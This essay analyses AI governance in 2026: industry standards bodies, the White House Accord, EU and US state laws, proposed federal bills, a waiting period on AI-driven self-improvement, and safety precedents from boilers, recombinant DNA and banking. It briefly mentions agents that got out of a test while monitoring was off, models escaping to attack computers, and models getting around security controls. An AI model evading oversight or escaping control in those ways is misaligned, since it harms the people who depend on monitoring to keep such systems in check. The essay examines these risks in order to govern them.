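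Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon discussing such a body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. By late September, the companies planned for the body to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, and they hoped to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

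They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. The reports do not describe what enforcement powers the body would have.

A private body for AI developers would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, a federal agency (the Securities and Exchange Commission) approves its rules, and FINRA can expel firms that break them. An AI developer could decline to join a private body, or leave when a standard became inconvenient.

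Federal oversight can also protect self-regulation from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court found that the exchange had violated the Sherman Act by ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to outside dealers. No federal agency could review that order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over them. A private AI body that ordered a developer to stop would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*.

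OpenAI's plans leave similar gaps. Stan reports that in September the company asked the US government to lead a global push for standards on self-improving AI systems. OpenAI has also promised to work on voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support". It says international rules should determine when development slows or stops, but leaves the conditions for others to negotiate.

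OpenAI's other, more modest work includes *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which supports the Appia Foundation. The foundation wants to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. This could help an auditor compare test results from different developers, and any shared trigger would require such comparisons.

AI companies have had difficulty arranging even cooperation on testing, which would not require them to stop anything. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

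### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. This group is wider than the three companies behind the standards body, and it includes Meta. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against that body.

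The Accord is one page long and voluntary. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Judging by the deadlines the companies later accepted, the layers are technical controls on models, an internal safety monitoring team, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

Each layer can catch mistakes that another misses. In the July incident, technical controls might have blocked the agents' route out of the test. An internal team might have noticed that the monitoring was off, and an auditor could have checked whether the team had looked. A board committee could then have demanded an explanation from the chief executive. But a company appoints its own team, auditor and directors, so a chief executive who wants to continue may face little resistance from them.

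PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that many of the executives at the signing had called for a slowdown, but none of the Accord's main commitments is a promise to slow down. Trump called the document "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

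The table compares the year's main attempts with the five terms of a workable agreement.

| Term | Staff letter | Planned standards body | OpenAI's September plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Not specified | Perhaps a failed test before release | Still to be negotiated | No halt |
| What lifts it | Not specified | Not specified | Still to be negotiated | No halt |
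| Who judges | Not specified | Certified auditors | Not specified | Each company's auditor and board committee |
| How others see compliance | Tools still to be developed | Audits and incident reports | Common standards still to be written | External audits |
| What follows a breach | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No stated penalty |

The Accord probably carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit what anyone can build. The risk could grow if the companies added a joint halt. The White House's involvement would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court ruled that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity.

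### What has happened since

Trump followed the Accord with a Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC is therefore unlikely to sue over the Accord itself, but states and private plaintiffs still could.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one working group deals with the Accord, and a defence official is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. But their first official meeting did not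 discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored the warning.

On 3 December the six companies accepted dates for their commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the controls should prevent models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.

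These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they don't show whether the auditor is any good, and the Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. The News International also notes that the Accord is unclear about what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

The word "internal" is a bigger problem if the Accord is to grow into a common baseline. Each company is to set its own minimum, so the six could end up with six different standards. They could still compare these after the January deadline and adopt the strictest workable version of each control.

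### Who should write the rules

Critics object to companies writing their own rules. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. One worry is that the rules will be too weak. This is plausible, since only a minority of the material changes Zhu found in companies' existing commitments strengthened them.

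Large companies might also use safety rules to shut out smaller ones. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford a $10 million audit, but a start-up may not be able to. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers have already objected to a government framework that the large companies accepted in August. The administration has not published that framework, so companies that were not part of the discussions cannot easily find out what they would have to do.

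Both worries can apply to the same rule, because a rule that requires little of companies can still be expensive to document. Large companies would pass easily with the compliance systems they already have, while newcomers would have to pay for the paperwork.

OpenAI compares shared AI standards to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. But companies can also manipulate such standards to keep out competitors. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law. It added that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest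 from biasing the result.

Supporters of an industry body can reply that the companies have much of the relevant knowledge, and that the version with federal oversight stalled in Washington. A government regulator might also serve whoever is president rather than the public. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

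That reply is convincing only if the body is independent of the companies as well. Its founders could give outsiders a majority of the votes, publish every standard and let any developer apply for certification on the same terms. They could also exempt models far below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups the cost of an audit. These measures would address much of the worry about shutting out rivals and make the body easier to defend in court. But they would not oblige a developer to join, or to stop when it failed a test.

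## What the law requires and what proposed laws would add

A law can bind developers that would never sign an agreement, and developers face much less risk of antitrust suits for obeying a law than for making an agreement with each other. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. These laws could serve as a baseline only if they specify the safety requirements, rather than just requiring each developer to write and publish its own.

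### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a general-purpose model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. It may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it must test the model (partly by trying to provoke failures), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

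The Act doesn't state how much risk is too much. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code requires every signatory to consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories' security has to withstand insiders and attackers without state backing, and they have to report the most urgent incidents within two days. They also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is the closest that any law now in force comes to a check that developers must pass before training. But each signatory writes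 its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one company could stop at a point where another continues.

The EU has also begun to relax other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, in some cases until August 2028, because committees were late in writing the technical standards. The proposal did not change the timetable for frontier models. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (September 2026), Stanciuc compared OpenAI's requests to rules that Brussels "has just agreed to thin out".

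### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model reaches one, how they protect model weights and how they manage risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

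The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover, but not what the company must promise about them. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic could therefore legally drop its promise to pause. The requirement to publish and justify changes does address the unannounced changes that Zhu found.

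New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, but it is less useful if the framework itself is weak. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this criticism of the audits in OpenAI's federal proposal, which builds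 on the three state laws. The companies would also choose and pay their auditors, and hardly anybody is yet qualified to do the work.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A publicly reported violation might still cost a company far more in lost customers than in fines.

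None of the four laws makes developers meet a common list of requirements before they train a model. Legislators in California and New York have passed bills that came closer to this. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have security protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's current law, which meant dropping the ban.

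Stanciuc reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later pushed to make it tougher. In September 2026 it backed four more California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protecting children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them by the time OpenAI published its requests to Congress.

### Federal practice in 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law, but the federal government has blocked models without one. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6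 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats these interventions as licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

These events show that the government can stop a release within days. But a developer can't prepare for a requirement it hasn't seen, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework. A company that has to guess what officials want may put more effort into pleasing them than into safety. Without published criteria, officials can also be more lenient with a company they favour, and that would be hard to prove.

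The September White House Accord is public but voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force. That would make its audits mandatory, but each company would still write its own internal standards.

### From transparency to a speed limit

Anthropic's proposals have grown stricter as its view of the danger has changed. In 2025 it supported laws that required only transparency. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, that legislation written before the risks were clear might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. By then he considered the risks clear enough to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, models above a threshold of computing power would need outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological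 weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

Under this proposal, a model could be stopped at release, which would have been too late to prevent the July attack. Amodei's September plan covers earlier stages of development. Its first step is to embed evaluators in every frontier company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified. The steps need not happen in that order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

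On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

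The court requirement protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it places the burden of proof on the government. "Imminent" is also hard to apply to a model that might do harm only after someone misuses it or it helps build a more dangerous successor.

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which are stronger than the October bill on all these points.

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
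2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

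Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting a "well-defined administrative process" for decisions to block a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgments. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

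Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

### How the speed limit would work

Companies have for years used AI to help improve AI, for example by having it write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants to prohibit that extreme without banning the ordinary uses, and proposes a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use it to make future models more capable. An agency could later extend the wait substantially.

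The wait would slow developers relatively little at today's pace and most if development began to accelerate out of control. Suppose that each model does most of the work of building the next one. If a generation takes a year, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If AI systems eventually cut the work to one month, developers could produce twelve generations a year without a wait, but only about three with a 90-day wait or four with a 60-day wait.

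Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

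Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. A law would delay Anthropic's American rivals by the same amount, so a longer wait should be easier for Anthropic to bear.

California may be the first to test such requirements. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill would cap the share of computing power they could use for frontier research and make them wait after finishing each model before using it for that research. From July, a state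 office could limit progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety.

The bill leaves blank its two most important numbers, the share and the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues advised one of its sponsors and support it, but they see several ways around it. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt, and a new small model may soon be better at research than an older large one. Start-ups could also use the newest models for research without waiting, and their results might reach the large developers. Developers could choose how to measure their computing power, and their reports would not need an independent check until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

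### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June. It would turn the common elements of the three state laws into national rules and stop states from regulating the same risks. It would also require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined each provision to find out what the blueprint would need to work.

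Khan mainly objects that CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. A developer that disagreed could release the model anyway after publishing the findings and its response. It would remain liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. For example, if CAISI could finish six evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted ten models, four could be released unexamined, and that number would grow as developers submitted more. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that no single official could stop a company from releasing a model, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim.

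Timing is another difficulty, because Congress can override state laws in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. In the meantime, California's rules would have lapsed without a working replacement. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop these tests with the companies it will test. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure of self-improvement effectively decides what counts as dangerous, and wants the public body to have the final say. Since there are only about five frontier developers, the government could also do the assessments itself instead of building a new industry of private assessors.

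OpenAI proposed further requirements in September. According to Stanciuc, they include mandatory monitoring for misalignment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before deployment. The company has also endorsed a bill that would require third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That bill is the FRONTIER Act, one of three federal bills that plausibly deserve attention.

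### Bills in Congress

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both would rely on independent organisations to examine the models.

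The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to a baseline. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release, and every model would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. It could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once.

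The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the definitions cover systems people already use. The act differs from minimum safety requirements because meeting them would not allow a developer to build superintelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

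| Proposal | Before building a more capable model | Before release | Who could stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | No specific condition | Outside testing | Government |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessment, and a wait before the newest model can help | Testing by an agency or licensed testers | Government |
| OpenAI, June | No specific condition | CAISI evaluation | Nobody, if the evaluation is complete or late |
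| SAFE AI Act | Any limits on growth that CAISI sets | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| California's SB 27 | Cap on computing power for research, and a wait | No specific condition | State authorities |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause on advanced development | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Government, by enforcing the ban |

Only the SAFE AI Act would have the government write common safety standards, and those standards do not exist yet. SB 27 instead limits the speed of development and leaves safety standards to others, but developers could comply fully and still build a dangerous model a few months later.

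Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a federal law more likely. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans have seen that inaction hurt them in the midterm elections and may now cooperate. Trump has already withdrawn models by order, so he might accept a law that confirms his power to do so, though probably not one that limits it.

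### Agreements across borders

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to preserve the American lead. Stanton lists these as controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Lifland would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to convince China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume at the slowest pace that kept it ahead. Under Lifland's plan, the US would lose some of its lead if the talks failed, while Amodei's plan gives China less reason to believe that the US would ever stop.

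The two governments have so far agreed mostly to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel doesn't require either side to prevent a model from escaping, but it could help if one escaped and attacked computers in the other country, since that country might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

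Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. Neither government has published a threshold, a safeguard or a way to check on the other.

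Britain has proposed a wider compact through the G20, whose presidency it holds for 2027. The group includes the US, China and the EU, so its members govern nearly all frontier developers. Because the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules, each government would have to write any common requirements into its own law. A compact could still give governments a shared text to copy, much as American states have copied from one another.

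## What earlier safety standards show

Supporters of minimum safety requirements for AI often point to industries that became safer under shared standards. Critics reply that those standards came only after many deaths, once engineers had learned what was going wrong. The histories of steam boilers, recombinant DNA, bank capital and nuclear power give each side some support. The four cases differ in how much people understood when they wrote the standard, whether serious harm had already happened, who wrote and enforced the rules, and how the rules affected competition.

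### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam, at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt considered the danger of explosion unacceptable. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, describes what followed in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, engineers in Britain and the United States built high-pressure engines. Watt's firm could not have prevented this by refusing to build them itself, because many less skilled engineers were willing to take the risk. Watt's campaign against the new engines delayed their spread in Britain somewhat and pushed makers to add safety features.

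Makers fitted steam boilers with valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions became more common. Engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

In 1830 a steamboat explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Congress passed a weak safety law for steamboats in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which created the first federal agency to regulate private business.

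*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates the rate of steamboat explosions per mile travelled by passengers and crew. Its yearly figures average 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2.4 in 1853–57. Most of the improvement therefore came before the strong law, through many small changes to boats and boilers. One was a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened.

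The law of 1852 probably helped too. If the rate had kept falling only as fast as it had since the 1820s, it would have been about 6 in the mid-1850s, more than twice the actual figure. But the new pumps were also spreading around then, so the law can't explain the whole drop. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and publishing the results than by regulating.

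The steamboat law did not cover factory boilers, which insurers began to inspect instead. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured a boiler only after examining it. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that the company wrote its own construction standards in 1888 and that the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later. Nobody had to follow the standards, however, and owners could go without insurance. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. About 100,000 were in service at the end of that decade.

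In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the roof, the building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler three months before. The official explanation was a "hidden defect" (Thomson, 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*). Massachusetts then appointed a five-member board, which published compulsory rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 to write a code that every state could use, and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. The committee included boiler makers, professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer.

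These engineers understood steam fairly well by then, but they knew much less about how cracks grow in metal, so they used a safety margin. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook's history of boiler regulation in California, lists a safety factor of 5 for new boilers, so a boiler that would burst at 500 psi could run at no more than 100. California required a larger margin when inspectors had less information about a boiler's condition. Boilers over 20 years old with a type of seam that hid cracks from inspectors needed a factor of 5.5, which lowered the limit to 91 psi.

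Some manufacturers objected to the limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. One boiler engineer in Philadelphia accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. But makers also suffered without a common code, because states had begun writing their own, and a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in another. Brennan quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 different approval stamps. ASME had no power to enforce its code, so states and cities wrote it into law. In 1919 their chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to apply the code uniformly.

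When California considered the boiler code, local manufacturers feared that eastern companies would take over the market. Cook reports that the state's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost. Wartime demand may explain part of this, since the rules took effect in 1917. Still, a single design sold everywhere is cheaper to make than many local versions.

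The boiler accident figures are hard to interpret. In 1881, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that Hartford had recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880. In 1905, the year of the Brockton disaster, 383 people died. Britain, with about half the population and after several decades of inspection and stricter standards, had only 14 deaths that year. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper from about 1916, Fitch also blames the American deaths on rapid industrial growth and a national habit of "hustle".

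Thomson reports that American boiler explosions had fallen almost to zero by about 1970, even though steam pressures had risen from about 10 atmospheres to as much as 160. The code deserves some credit, but many factories also switched from steam to electricity over the same period. Manufacturers got better steel and replaced rivets with reliable welds, inspectors learned to find hidden cracks with X-rays and ultrasound, and scientists worked out how metal fractures. The code's main contribution may have been to make each of these technical improvements compulsory once engineers knew it worked. The first edition was a single book of 114 pages, and ASME now publishes 28 books.

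### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. These included giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, covered only a few kinds of work and was due to last until an international meeting could discuss the risks. There were no known violations. The meeting was held on 24–27 February 1975 at a conference centre on the Californian coast, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing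 Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

Participants at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous the research was, but almost all agreed that every experiment needed containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms with filtered air. They also set levels of biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists had to combine the two according to the estimated risk. For example, experiments with random fragments of primate DNA required either the strictest laboratory and weakened bacteria, or the second strictest and weakened bacteria that had also failed to survive in tests on animals.

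A bacterial strain counted as weakened if no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA in natural conditions. Scientists could test for this without knowing whether the DNA was harmful. When they agreed on the principle of using weakened bacteria at Asilomar, nobody had yet made a suitable strain. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, expected to produce one within weeks, but NIH did not certify it until the end of 1976. Until then, researchers who needed it had to wait or use a laboratory with stricter containment. This is a rare example of a field agreeing to a requirement that no one could yet meet and then meeting it within two years.

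Experiments over the next few years suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared. In one series, researchers gave mice bacteria containing DNA from a mouse virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment.

NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants, and each university had a committee to review experiments. Private companies promised to comply, but no law required them to. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

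The pause had little effect on competition because rival scientists all stopped and almost nobody was selling anything. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had "as yet" no practical application. A few years later money was at stake, and the guidelines affected who made insulin first. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make it with human DNA had to fly to a military laboratory in England to find strict enough containment, and its experiment failed. The start-up Genentech and its partners succeeded first by building the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently. Genentech broke no rule, but the case shows that where a safety rule sets its limits can decide who wins a commercial race.

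Asilomar is the best precedent for agreeing on safeguards before an accident. But it can't show that the safeguards prevented one, because the experiments turned out to be fairly safe. Biologists also wrote most of the rules for their own research, and the organisers left deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, off the agenda. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the meeting's wider implications controversial.

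AI researchers have compared the risks of AI with those of recombinant DNA for at least a decade. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Katja Grace that found both sets of risks were novel and difficult to reason about. But the financial pressure on AI developers in 2026 is much closer to what companies faced in the race to make insulin with recombinant DNA than to what researchers faced in 1974.

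### Bank capital

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s several Latin American governments stopped repaying their loans, which revealed that many large banks had too little capital to survive heavy losses. But a country that forced its own banks to hold more would have put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

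Suppose depositors want 5% interest a year and owners want a 15% return. A bank that funds each loan with 8% capital and 92% deposits pays 5.8% for its money. A foreign rival with only 3% capital pays 5.3%, so it can undercut the safer bank by half a percentage point on every loan. American bankers made this complaint about Japanese banks in the 1980s. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries and companies are players.

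Central banks and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed on a common minimum in July 1988. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988), known as the Basel Accord, gave banks until the end of 1992 to meet it. The minimum was 8% of a bank's assets after weighting each asset for risk. Euromoney's *Basel I* gives the main weights as 0% for government debt, 50% for secured mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. An invented bank with assets of $100 million might look like this:

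| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Loans to companies | $40 million | 100% | $40 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $60 million |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $60 million, or $4.8 million.

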